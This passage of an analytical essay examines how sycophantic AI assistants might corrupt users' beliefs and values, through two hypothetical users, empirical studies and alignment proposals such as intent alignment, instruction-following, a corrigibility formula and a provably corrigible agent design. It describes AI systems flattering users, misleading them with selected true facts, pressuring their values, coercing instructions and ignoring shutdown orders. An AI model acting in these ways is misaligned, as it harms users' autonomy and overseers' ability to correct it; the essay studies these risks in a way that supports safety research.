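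This suggests that false beliefs were sustaining part of these people's hostility, since removing the beliefs reduced it. The rest could have had other causes, or could have begun with the conspiracy theory and become independent of it. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities because the researchers didn't observe how anyone came to believe the theory. About a month later, the people who had talked about their theory still believed it less than the others did. Among the initially hostile, the difference in favourability was no longer statistically significant, though this group was small.

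### What could outlast the correction

The simplest possibility is that a feeling outlasts the false belief that caused it. Suppose Ben's assistant also convinced him that his manager had blocked his promotion. He later learns, and accepts, that she had argued for it, but he still resents her. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports such effects in three experiments, where negative information about a politician continued to affect people's attitudes after it had been discredited, even when the correction came immediately.

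Thorson's earlier dissertation, *Belief Echoes* (2013), distinguishes two causes. In an *affective* echo, the accusation makes a stronger impression than its correction, largely without the person noticing. In a *cognitive* echo, the person accepts that the accusation was false but reasons that other bad things about the politician are now more likely to be true. If Ben reasons this way and thinks his manager must have done something to attract suspicion, that is another belief we could check and correct. Only the affective echo would be a change of preference, and it would be limited to disliking one person. It would become value drift if Ben came to care less about loyalty to colleagues in general.

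Sycophancy usually involves praise, and correcting false praise of someone can leave people with a lower opinion of them than if they had never read the praise. In *Beliefs Don't Always Persevere* (2013), Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler asked 253 students to rate a fictional state senator, Michael Davis, on a ten-point scale. Students who read only his biography gave him 6.6. Those who also read that he had sponsored a bill for free college tuition gave him 7.1, but those who then read a correction saying that a different senator called Davis had sponsored it gave him 5.8. The researchers attribute this to people overestimating how much the false praise had influenced them and so correcting too far. Some of the drop may also come from students comparing him with the other Davis, who had really sponsored the bill.

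So when Ben learns that his assistant overpraised his plan, he may end up thinking less of it than before they talked. The effect of praising Ben himself might last longer. Cobb and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented feedback on how well they had done. The feedback still influenced how they rated their own ability after the experimenters admitted inventing it. But the lasting effect was on a belief about themselves, and the experiment had no group without feedback to show how much the praise had contributed.

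Ben may also need to justify his resignation. He gave up a good pension, and it hurts to think that he did it because of a wrong forecast. He can ease the discomfort by deciding that pensions never mattered much to him. Leon Festinger described such adjustments in his theory of *cognitive dissonance*, published in 1957. If this happens to Ben, correcting his forecast could strengthen this change in his values, because his resignation would look more foolish and he would have more to justify.

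This process requires an action, and AI systems can prompt actions. In Sharma and colleagues' audit, some users who had accepted a false belief then ended relationships or moved home. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, that used AI models to urge people to sign real petitions. In the second, persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. A strategy based on information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy of escalating commitments raised it by 20.6 points.

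In the two experiments, a version's effect on opinions didn't predict its effect on signing. One experiment tested only 15 versions and the other eight, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the results suggest that an assistant can get people to act without first changing what they believe, especially if they already sympathise. Justifying the action afterwards could then change their values, even if nobody had told them anything false. The experiments didn't follow people for long enough to show whether signing changed what they cared about.

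Ben's new identity and friends could have a similar effect. He now calls himself a founder, and the people he has dinner with admire risk and joke about office workers. Learning the true odds won't bring his old colleagues back. He may praise risk only to win his friends' approval, which would be an instrumental preference, but after a year of praising it he may value it for its own sake. One strategy in the petition experiments was *identity labelling*, in which a persuader encourages people to see themselves as a certain kind of person. It too made people more likely to sign, but again we don't know whether they went on seeing themselves that way.

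He may also have acquired new tastes. He started working alone because he wrongly thought it would make him rich, but he has discovered that he loves quiet mornings and having no boss, and would enjoy them whatever he believed about the money. It would be odd to call this corruption, since people often discover what they like by accident. We might judge differently if an assistant had convinced him that he could beat a roulette wheel and he had acquired a craving for gambling. In both cases a false belief led to a lasting change in what he wants, so proving that link isn't enough to prove preference corruption. We would also need a standard for judging whether the change was legitimate.

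The best evidence that weeks of use can change what people want concerns their desire to use the assistant itself. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, or to use no AI. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than for people with the neutral AI. People with the sycophantic AI also felt more understood as the weeks passed, but they were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral AI. They therefore probably wanted to return because of how the conversations felt rather than because they had become more confident.

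Finally, a sycophantic assistant can give Ben fewer chances to find out that he is wrong. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), people discussed a financial misconception with an AI that had not been told to correct it. The misconception became more entrenched in 27.6% of cases, compared with 10.8% among people who did an unrelated task. Writing out their reasons without an AI had about half as much effect. By contrast, people became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first model and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one.

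People may also stop asking others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports another experiment, with 592 people. Those who had discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough, and expected that it would take more effort for a friend, relative or partner to understand them. Both effects were small, and people didn't spend less time with others during the three-week experiment.

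Going without a correction can't by itself make a preference survive a later one, but it gives the other processes more time. If Ben's friend had corrected him the next morning, Ben would not have spent long justifying his resignation, and he would have had no founders' dinners or new routine. If these processes matter, a correction after a day should restore more of his old preferences than the same correction after a year.

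### When values come first

Ben might have told his assistant about the business because he was already tired of being careful. He wanted the plan to work, so he described it favourably and welcomed the 50%. A year later he has a false belief and a taste for risk, but in that case he had the taste for risk before the false belief. Psychologists call reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants *motivated reasoning*, and a sycophantic assistant makes it easier.

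Moral values can shape factual beliefs in this way too. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, studied dilemmas in which an act seems wrong in itself but might do good, such as capital punishment. They found that the more immoral people considered an act, the less good they believed it would do. Someone who thinks executions are wrong whatever their effects also tends to think they don't deter murder, and so no longer faces a dilemma. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, this was more common among people who had strong moral convictions and considered themselves well informed. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, use the term "factualization" for inventing factual-sounding support for a moral view.

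*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate reasons to believe something the evidence didn't support, such as that a friend is innocent of a crime. Someone who thinks this way may see no reason to drop a belief when the evidence goes against it.

However, most people's values seem to make some facts harder to accept, but not impossible. In Nyhan and colleagues' first experiment, some participants who read the correction also read that Trump's campaign chairman disputed the crime figures and their source. This weakened the correction more among Trump's supporters than among Hillary Clinton's, but Trump's supporters still ended up with more accurate beliefs than supporters who had read his claim without a fact-check.

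An assistant could also change someone's values first, which might then change their beliefs. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules and the other from the consequences for overall well-being. Each group moved towards its version's principles. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they relied on rules and by 0.98 in how much they relied on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

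This evidence of persistence is better than Teng and colleagues' two-week result because the groups started out alike and each serves as a comparison for the other. However, people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. If the change is real, it did not require a false belief. If Liu and Ditto are right, people who become more willing to judge actions by their consequences may later adjust their factual beliefs to fit. A researcher who first measured both after that might wrongly conclude that the beliefs had changed the values.

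### Why mediation analysis can't settle it

Researchers often study chains of causes with *mediation analysis*. Here they would randomly assign people to a sycophantic or a neutral assistant and estimate how much the sycophantic one changes beliefs ($a$). They would then estimate how strongly beliefs predict values among people who had the same assistant ($b$). The part of the effect that passes through beliefs is supposed to be

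$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b.$$

However, the study randomizes only which assistant each participant gets. Suppose flattery makes everyone 2 points keener on risk, and forecasts have no effect on values. Suppose also that half the participants were restless to begin with. Restless people make more optimistic forecasts, and they become 1 point keener on risk during the study whichever assistant they have.

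| Assistant | Participants | Forecast of success | Shift towards risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Settled | 30% | 0 |
| Neutral | Restless | 40% | 1 |
| Sycophantic | Settled | 50% | 2 |
| Sycophantic | Restless | 60% | 3 |

The sycophantic assistant raises forecasts by 20 points, so $a$ is 20. Among people with the same assistant, a forecast that is 10 points higher goes with 1 more point of risk-taking, so $b$ is 0.1. The product is 2, which equals the assistant's whole effect on risk-taking. Researchers would conclude from this analysis that false forecasts caused all of the drift, although correcting the forecasts would not reduce it. They could adjust for restlessness if they had measured it, but they can't be sure that they have measured everything that affects both forecasts and values.

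The three-week experiment shows how hard such figures are to interpret. In its analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the shift towards asking the AI for advice, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and being in a good mood for 34%. These add up to 141%, so they can't be separate shares of one effect. Someone who feels understood will probably also find a conversation helpful and leave in a better mood. The researchers could randomise the AI but not how understood people felt.

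Beliefs are easier to change separately, because we can correct them.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would randomise both the assistant and the correction. Researchers could recruit people who are considering something risky but reversible, such as a small side business. They would first ask participants for forecasts and for their beliefs about what would happen if they failed. They would measure values separately, using a questionnaire such as Schwartz's and choices whose odds and consequences are given. Participants would then use a sycophantic or a neutral assistant for three weeks.

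At the end of the three weeks, a random half of each group would receive a correction. It should explain why the false picture had looked convincing, because people need an alternative explanation to replace a false one, as *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) notes. It should also not tell people what to care about. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot gave people only facts but framed them in terms of values that conflicted with their position, and some became more committed to that position.

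The neutral group needs the correction too, since learning about business failures could make anyone more cautious. Researchers would check immediately that the correction had changed people's beliefs, because otherwise the rest of the experiment couldn't show whether beliefs play a role in changing values. About six weeks later they would measure beliefs and values again. They should compare the full groups, including people who rejected the correction, because those people may have had different values from the start.

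The main result would be the difference in values between the sycophantic and neutral groups, first without the correction and then with it.

| Difference without correction | Difference with correction | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Sycophancy caused no drift that the study could detect |
| Clear | None | The change depended on the false beliefs and ended with them |
| Clear | Smaller | Part of the change depended on the beliefs and part did not |
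| Clear | Just as large | The change no longer depended on the beliefs, or never had |
| None | Clear | Being corrected after flattery changed people's values |

The result in the second row would be good news, because correcting people's beliefs would be enough to protect their values, at least over a few weeks. It could also mean that the questionnaire measured instrumental preferences. The result in the last row is possible, because the students' harsh verdict on Michael Davis shows that a retraction can move people's views past where they started.

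The fourth row is the hardest to interpret. False beliefs might have led people to act, and the need to justify those actions might then have sustained the change in their values. Or the assistant's flattery might have changed their values directly, as in the invented example, with the beliefs playing no part. A third group, corrected within a day of each false claim and before they could act on it, would help to distinguish these explanations. If early correction prevents the drift and late correction doesn't reverse it, false beliefs started the change but aren't needed to sustain it, which would be the clearest evidence for the whole chain. If neither correction makes a difference, the assistant probably changed people's values in some other way.

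Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose the correction reduces the difference between the two assistants by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in the three-week experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need

$$n = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} = 784$$

people in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in total, before adding anyone for the early correction. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance. If people's first answers predict their later ones well (a correlation of 0.7), adjusting for them would reduce the total to about 1,600. Researchers would have to recruit more than that, because some people would drop out before the final survey.

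Researchers would also have to avoid doing the harm they want to study. Costello and colleagues corrected participants' new false beliefs within the same session, but this experiment would leave some people uncorrected for weeks. One solution is to recruit people who already use a sycophantic assistant and randomly give some of them a less sycophantic version, so that nobody gets a worse assistant than they had. Everyone would receive the correction at the end. The decisions would still have to be small, and nobody could ethically encourage participants to resign from their jobs. Larger sacrifices probably take more justifying, so a null result would be weak evidence about someone in Ben's position.

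## Whether an instruction-following or corrigible assistant would notice

An experiment on thousands of people could show what sycophancy does to values on average, but an assistant has to judge from a single case. Suppose Ben and Carla didn't resign straight after their conversations, and each now asks a new assistant to draft a resignation letter. Ben still believes his business has a 50% chance of succeeding. Carla knows the chance is 30%, but her old assistant spent a week urging her to care less about security, even after she asked it to stop. She can't say what changed her mind, and she is glad it changed. We count her preference as corrupted.

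To notice the damage, the new assistant needs a signal that would look different if the damage hadn't happened. For Ben, that signal is the record of similar businesses. For Carla, the assistant would have to look at her old conversations and judge how she changed. The assistant also needs a reason to look for the signal, which depends on what its designers built it to do.

Researchers have proposed several goals for AI systems that would keep them on their users' side. They mostly had in mind systems far more powerful than today's assistants, but we can still consider how an assistant with each goal would respond to Ben and Carla.

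### An assistant that tries to do what its user wants

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a widely used definition of intent alignment, in which he calls the principal the "operator". He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the operator wants but may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or not know all of the operator's preferences. Learning more would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

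Christiano illustrates the definition with an AI that thinks its operator likes apples and goes to buy some, when the operator prefers oranges. The AI is trying to do what the operator wants *de dicto* (under that description) but not *de re*, because buying apples, the specific thing it is trying to do, isn't what the operator wants. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading, so this AI counts as aligned.

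Ben asks for a letter only because he expects the business to succeed. An assistant that aims at "what Ben wants" and knows the true chance of success can work out that the letter won't get him that, because by his own utilities quitting is worth 2 and staying is worth 20. So the assistant has a reason to tell him the odds before it writes anything. If it doesn't know the odds either, it will make the mistake of writing the letter, but it will still be aligned by Christiano's definition.

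For Carla, what she asks for and what would satisfy her are the same. At the true chance and by her present utilities, quitting is worth 23 and staying 20. An assistant that knew every fact about her business and every detail of her current preferences would find nothing to correct. It would find a problem only if it used the utilities she had a week ago, and Christiano's definition doesn't tell it to. He acknowledges that "what H wants", where H is the operator, is very unclear, and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

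Carla may have a lasting wish not to be pressured into new values. An assistant that does what she wants would then look for signs of pressure. In the debate that followed Christiano's definition, someone suggested that an AI could follow such preferences about how a person's values evolve. Wei Dai replied that this might make the problem look too easy. Mathematicians want their beliefs to be true, not just to develop in a way they like. If there are also truths about what people should value, an AI could follow Carla's preferences about change and still help her towards the wrong values. The old assistant may also have talked her out of minding the pressure.

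Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the definition because it separates an AI's motivation from its competence, and he considered motivation the more urgent problem. Dai objected that this division makes protecting people's values from manipulation look like a matter of competence, and so less important. Shah thought a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values. He was less hopeful about the AI defending those values, because defending them probably takes a lot of skill that the AI wouldn't have time to acquire first, but he thought that danger was further away.

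### An assistant that follows instructions and checks them

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, proposes a narrower goal. His instruction-following system tries to learn only what people usually mean by what they say, not what its user wants. It also checks its understanding with the user, so Herd calls the approach *do what I mean and check*. The system is meant to act like a good employee who, when first asked to prepare a report, confirms which report it is, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. Such an employee wouldn't clear the boss's calendar without asking, even if sure that the boss needed a holiday.

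Checking with the user exposes a misread instruction, but the assistant has read both instructions correctly. If it asks Ben and Carla whether they really want to resign, both will say yes. Herd also suggests that the system predict the likely results of a major request before carrying it out. This prediction is much more useful for Ben, because he learns that the assistant expects a 30% chance of success.

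| What the assistant checks | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user mean to resign? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the user still want the letter if the chance is 30%? | No, if he accepts the figure | Yes |
| Does security matter less to the user than it did last month? | No | Yes, and she is glad |
| Can the user explain the change? | There is nothing to explain | No |

Herd's proposal covers only the first two rows. The third requires a record from last month and a reason to consult it, and the fourth begins to test whether the change was legitimate. Even after all four checks, Carla can sincerely confirm that she wants the letter, and she will confirm it more firmly the more her old assistant changed her. An assistant whose main goal is to carry out instructions will then write the letter.

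The second row may not help Ben either. One critic of Herd's plan doubted that people could get the truth just by instructing an AI to tell it. When nobody can quickly check an answer, the AI can say what the person hopes to hear, and may believe it too. Ben won't know for years whether his business will succeed, and he badly wants the answer to be yes.

*Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (Herd, 2025) lists four problems with Herd's own proposal. The closest to Carla's case is that a system determined to complete its last instruction has a reason to stop its user from giving a new one. Herd proposes making it the system's highest priority to accept future instructions. He adds in parentheses that the system might also need to be carefully instructed not to coerce the user into giving particular instructions, which is the list's only mention of the system influencing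 its user.

The other three problems concern different failures. One is that an impostor might give the system orders, or someone might trick it into ignoring its rules. Carla would pass any identity check, because she is still Carla. Another is that people might give foolish or malicious instructions, but in the essay Herd treats these as the people's own fault and doesn't ask whether an AI made them foolish. Finally, a system with several goals and a memory might gradually reinterpret its goals, which is value drift in the AI rather than in its user.

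A year earlier, Herd had warned more explicitly that a system might manipulate its user if it took following instructions to an extreme. He advised users to question the system and give it background instructions before it became capable of manipulating them. Carla would have needed this advice a week sooner.

In the discussion of the 2025 essay, one commenter argued that "do what I mean" brings back the problem of learning people's values, which Herd had hoped to avoid. The commenter imagined an overly proactive assistant that responds to a request for coffee by reorganising the person's life so that they sleep better and no longer want it. Another commenter asked what an assistant should conclude about someone who keeps trying to give up smoking, since either the smoking or the attempts to quit could be the mistake. To interpret Carla, the assistant would have to decide whether her new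 boldness or her old caution is the mistake.

Herd replied that an instruction-following assistant tolerates such errors better than one that acts on its own idea of people's values, because it can always ask. Asking helps when the assistant is unsure what a person means, but it doesn't help with Carla, because her old assistant changed the answers she would give.

### A formula that compares values with and without the AI

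Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes training an AI to have corrigibility as its only basic goal. He calls the plan Corrigibility as Singular Target, or CAST. Any other basic goal could give the AI a reason to resist correction.

An example from Harms's debate with Herd shows how this differs from doing what someone wants. On Monday, Harms wants to feel like exercising on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that serves his wants might change him anyway, but he argues that a corrigible one would follow his instructions and leave his desires alone, even if his mistrust were unjustified. Herd thought a good assistant would ask Harms, since he both wants and doesn't want the change.

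In 2024 Harms tried to express corrigibility as a formula:

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's policy, $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing, and $V$ stands for the principal's values. *Empowerment* is how much more power the principal has than if the AI had done nothing. The second factor compares the probability distribution of the principal's values under $\pi$ with the distribution under $\pi_0$. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as their overlap shrinks to nothing.

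Suppose that Carla, left alone, has a 90% chance of staying cautious and a 10% chance of becoming bold, and that an AI's persuasion would make these chances equal. One version of the second factor that Harms suggests is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

$$D = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.51, \qquad e^{-0.51} = 0.6.$$

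Persuading her would therefore lower the AI's score by 40%. Unlike Christiano's definition or Herd's checks, this formula directly penalises a change in values. But the AI would still score higher by changing Carla's values if that let it raise her empowerment by more than two-thirds, because the formula multiplies the two factors.

The penalty would be the same if Carla had changed her mind after an excellent discussion of philosophy, and Harms calls this a bad feature that he doesn't know how to fix. Steven Byrnes objected in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant terminal values, not plans. An AI may tell him that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering.

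According to this reply, the AI loses nothing by telling Ben that his chance is 30%, even though he will then want to keep his job. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but he still had no idea how to give such an abstract goal to the kind of AI he studies, which would have a brain-like design.

### Whether the formula also protects beliefs

If the formula protects values, an AI might leave them alone and steer people's actions instead. A commenter asked Harms why it wouldn't get Alice to order pizza every time, if pizza were the easiest food to supply. His answer depends on how he defines power:

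$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}\big[v(d(v', a_v))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[v(d(v', a_{v'}))\big].$$

We pick two sets of values, $v$ and $v'$, at random from those a person might have. Someone with values $v$ would take action $a_v$, and $d(v', a)$ is the outcome when the person takes action $a$ and the AI can see signs of values $v'$, for example in their body language. Both terms use $v$ to score the outcome. Power is high when people get better results by acting on their own values than by acting on somebody else's. If Alice orders pizza regardless of what she values, the two terms are equal and her power is zero, so an AI that controlled her orders would score badly.

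We can apply this to Ben's false forecast. Suppose a person is equally likely to have Ben's values or Carla's new ones, the true chance is 30%, and the outcome depends only on whether the person quits. The numbers in brackets are each decision's true value to the person who makes it.

| What the AI tells the person | With Ben's values | With Carla's new values | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Stays (20) | Quits (23) | 21.5 − 16.25 = 5.25 |
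| 40% | Stays (20) | Quits (23) | 21.5 − 16.25 = 5.25 |
| 50% | Quits (2) | Quits (23) | 12.5 − 12.5 = 0 |

The 16.25 is the average of 20, 2, 20 and 23, the results when people act on randomly chosen values. An AI that says 50% makes everyone quit, so their decision no longer depends on what they care about. It destroys their power as completely as the AI that always makes Alice order pizza, so Harms's answer works here.

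An AI that says 40% loses nothing, because nobody decides differently. Harms averages over a far wider range of values, so in his full version the AI would lose something by telling this lie, because it would change the decisions of people whose switching points fall between 30% and 40%. Even in that version, the AI loses nothing by telling a falsehood that changes no decisions.

### Damage that was there before the AI

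In the cases so far, the AI under test did the damage itself. Carla, however, comes to the new assistant with her values already changed. If this assistant did nothing, she would go on caring little about security, so the formula uses her new values as the standard. Helping her recover her old values would therefore lower the assistant's score.

Critics pointed out that, for the same reason, the AI couldn't protect its principal from manipulation by others. Harms agreed, and added that the AI might even manipulate its principal on behalf of people who would otherwise have done so themselves.

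He suggested comparing the principal's values only with what they would be if the AI froze for a moment. The AI could then build its principal a fortress against propaganda on request, because a minute's pause would make little difference to the principal's values. However, the baseline would then shift with those values. If each conversation changed Carla's values so little that the second factor was 0.99, the AI would lose 1% of its score each time, and no comparison would measure the total change. The cap on total distance in *Constructive Alignment* would prevent this.

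About a year after publishing the formula, Harms found a worse flaw in it. The formula defines power as one term minus another, so an AI can raise it by making the subtracted term as low as possible. In that term, the person's action always matches the values the AI can see. An AI that could recognise the match would score best by obeying people whose actions didn't match their values and making the world terrible for everyone else. That would harm most people, because real people's actions usually match their values.

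Harms now recommends discarding the formula except as a warning, although he still thinks corrigibility is a promising goal. The flaw is in the definition of power, so it doesn't affect the idea of comparing a person's values with a baseline. That idea has only the problems we have already described.

He also became more pessimistic about finding such faults by testing. A mechanic can stop an engine's grinding noise without fixing the fault that caused it. Engineers normally find out by using the engine, but with a very powerful AI that could be too late, and without a good theory of minds they won't know what else to check. Carla, similarly, could be content while a fault remains.

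### A design that requires true statements

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five separate scores instead of one. In order of priority, they reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects and being useful. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of usefulness can make up for a lie. The truthfulness score is

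$$U_3 = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if every message is true of } \langle S, O_A\rangle,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the actual state of the world and $O_A$ is what the assistant has observed.

This assistant could never have told Ben that his chance was 50%. But Ben already believed this when he arrived, and the assistant still scores +1 if it writes his letter without mentioning the odds, because it has said nothing false. It also scores +1 if it tells him about three businesses like his that succeeded and none that failed. The simulation of the truthful sycophant showed that selected facts can mislead people very effectively, but the score penalises only false statements.

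None of the five scores mentions the user's values. The one for side effects could include them, because it measures how much an action changes a list of quantities:

$$U_4 = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{b}[u^{(i)}(S)] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u^{(i)}(S)]\Big|.$$

Each $u^{(i)}$ is a quantity between 0 and 1, and $b$ and $b'$ are the assistant's beliefs about the world before and after the action. Nayebi's examples of these quantities are whether the off switch can still be reached and whether the power supply is safe. Designers could add a measure of how much Carla cares about security. If that measure was one of ten quantities and fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the assistant would lose 0.05. But like Harms's formula, this would penalise good changes too, and it would count only the assistant's own influence.

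Nayebi proves that corrigibility alone doesn't make an assistant beneficial, since a person can stay in control and still approve harmful actions. To guarantee benefit, the design needs further assumptions. One of them, *Vigilance*, is that the human always switches the assistant off when, given what the human knows, its proposed action is expected to be worse than shutting down.

Neither Ben nor Carla is vigilant in this sense. Ben approves the letter because he miscalculates what quitting is worth. Carla calculates correctly but uses her new utilities, and by her old ones she should have refused. The mathematics can't represent her mistake because it gives the human one fixed set of utilities. The truthfulness score at least prevents the assistant from causing an error like Ben's by lying, but no score prevents it from causing one like Carla's.

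Nayebi also proves an upper limit on how often an imperfectly trained assistant will fail, where failing means acting without approval, shutting itself off unasked, lying or having side effects. A week of true but relentless talk about freedom would not count as a failure unless the designers had put Carla's values on the list. They would then need a way to measure those values. Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness with existing tests of factual accuracy, but researchers have no comparable set of right answers for what Carla should care about.

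### Telling the assistant not to manipulate

Herd has a simpler solution. The user can tell the system that, above all, it must not manipulate them, and ask it to explain what it thinks manipulation means until they agree on a definition. It should also report borderline cases so that the user can decide. He accepts that there is no sharp line between manipulation and help, but thinks people can draw a line well enough for their own purposes.

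Byrnes doubts this would hold. He thinks people's goals always depend partly on outside influences, so they aren't settled enough to be a fixed point for measuring manipulation.

He also considers technical substitutes for a definition and finds that they don't separate good influence from bad. An AI that avoided large effects on the world would have to avoid giving good advice, which can have very large effects. Another idea is to identify agents as things whose results we can predict without knowing how they will get them. A person whom an AI had brainwashed into loving paperclips would still pass that test if they pursued paperclips cleverly.

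Byrnes also expects an AI with goals of its own to describe its influence in flattering terms, as people do. For example, the self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People* would probably have sold poorly if its title had called it a manual for manipulators. If so, an AI could manipulate people while sincerely wanting not to.

In the same discussion, another critic answered Herd with a thought experiment about an AI that wants a future full of pink ponies but never does anything its user would call manipulation. The AI would look for ways to persuade the user that didn't meet the user's definition, and an outside observer would call the result severe manipulation. Herd replied that an honest AI would, if asked, admit that it kept describing ponies favourably, and the user could tell it to stop. Herd found it acceptable if a user who heard this still came to want ponies, because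 that user must like them a lot. The critic objected that the AI could steer events so that the user never asked, or so that somebody else asked instead.

Whether the assistant would notice depends largely on when the user gives the instruction. If Carla had defined manipulation before that week and the assistant had kept to her definition, it would have had a standard that the week's events couldn't change. If it instead asked her about each borderline case as it arose, she would judge the tenth case after the first nine had influenced her.

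It also helps if Carla's definition describes methods rather than results. Anyone can check a transcript against a rule like "Don't return to a subject after I ask you to drop it", whereas "Don't give me values that aren't mine" leaves everything to judgment. The new assistant can check the first rule too if Carla shows it her old conversations.

The dispute matters less for beliefs, because deception can be defined without a theory of what people really want. One commenter on Byrnes's essay defined it as an AI telling someone falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give them incorrect beliefs, which they then act on in a way that serves the AI. Without the requirement that their actions serve the AI, this definition covers what happened to Ben, but not what happened to Carla, who believes nothing incorrect.

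Researchers have at least suggested some signals for cases like Carla's. One commenter proposed that every instruction should carry an ordinary amount of influence. An assistant asked to teach someone philosophy, for example, would neither prevent them from changing their mind nor steer them with cleverly chosen examples. A week of pressure is far more than a request for career advice normally involves, so this test would flag her case. Harms found the idea promising, but he imagined a propagandist who pays AI systems to brainwash their users, and pointed out that an assistant mustn't use its permitted influence for that. The test would therefore have to consider the kind of influence as well as the amount.

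The Alignment Research Center has sketched a more ambitious test, which a commenter on the same essay summarises. The AI considers everything it could do and the future versions of the person that would result, and takes an action only if those versions, taken together, approve. The test is meant to rule out, for example, a paperclip advertisement so persuasive that everyone who saw it would be grateful, because in most of the person's possible futures they never see the advertisement and would be appalled to learn what it does.

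Similarly, most of the weeks Carla could have had involve no pressure, and most of the resulting versions of her might reject what happened to her. ParetoUD requires every possible version of a person to agree, while this test needs only an overall verdict. But someone has to decide how much each version counts. The commenter also expects the method to fail for extremely intelligent systems if it relies only on future humans as judges.

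### Whether a loyal assistant can doubt its user

Wei Dai describes a further obstacle in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*. Training an AI to be aligned may make it certain that aligning with humans is right, and suppress reasoning that raises doubts. Or the AI may profess uncertainty about ethics in general without applying it to its own values, which would distort its thinking about what AI systems should value. It might also realise that its certainty is unjustified and hide this. Dai sees a similar conflict between corrigibility and good judgment about strategy and philosophy, because humans are not very good at strategy or philosophy.

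An assistant can doubt Ben's forecast using statistics alone, but to doubt Carla's new indifference to security, it has to consider that the person it serves may be wrong about what she wants. If Dai's argument is right, training could discourage such thoughts. However, the argument is untested, and doubting whether to serve Carla is different from doubting whether her latest wish is really hers. Developers might be able to discourage the first doubt and keep the second.

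An assistant can also doubt its user's stated wishes too much. Harms warned Herd that a system confident it knew its principal's real wishes might ignore an order to shut down. Similarly, an assistant that thought it knew Carla better than she did might refuse to write her letter. But it can notice the change without overruling her. It could tell Carla that her priorities shifted during a week of pressure and suggest waiting before she sends anything, then write the letter if she still wants it. She would stay in control and learn of a change she may not have noticed.

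### Which corruption each assistant would miss

| Proposal | Ben's false forecast | Carla's changed values | Harder to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's intent alignment | The assistant has a reason to correct it, if it knows the odds | Her request matches her present wishes, so nothing looks wrong unless she still objects to pressure | Preference corruption |
| Herd's do what I mean and check | Predicting the consequences exposes it, but confirming the instruction doesn't | She confirms the instruction either way | Preference corruption, if the assistant predicts consequences; otherwise it misses both |
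| Harms's formula | It matters only if it changes decisions | The formula penalises changes that the AI causes, but treats earlier ones as the standard | Belief corruption, if the AI causes the damage; preference corruption, if someone else already has |
| Nayebi's design | The assistant can't lie to him, but it can stay silent or select facts | No score covers them unless the designers add one | Preference corruption |

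Harms's formula is the exception because it includes the principal's values and leaves out the accuracy of their beliefs. Under this formula, an AI would lose points for making Carla slightly bolder, even if she never acted on it, but not for giving Ben a harmless false belief. Nayebi's design instead has a score for true statements and none for values. Designers could combine the two terms, but the combined system would still aim to protect the values Carla had on the morning she arrived.

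## Whether an assistant that learns from feedback would notice

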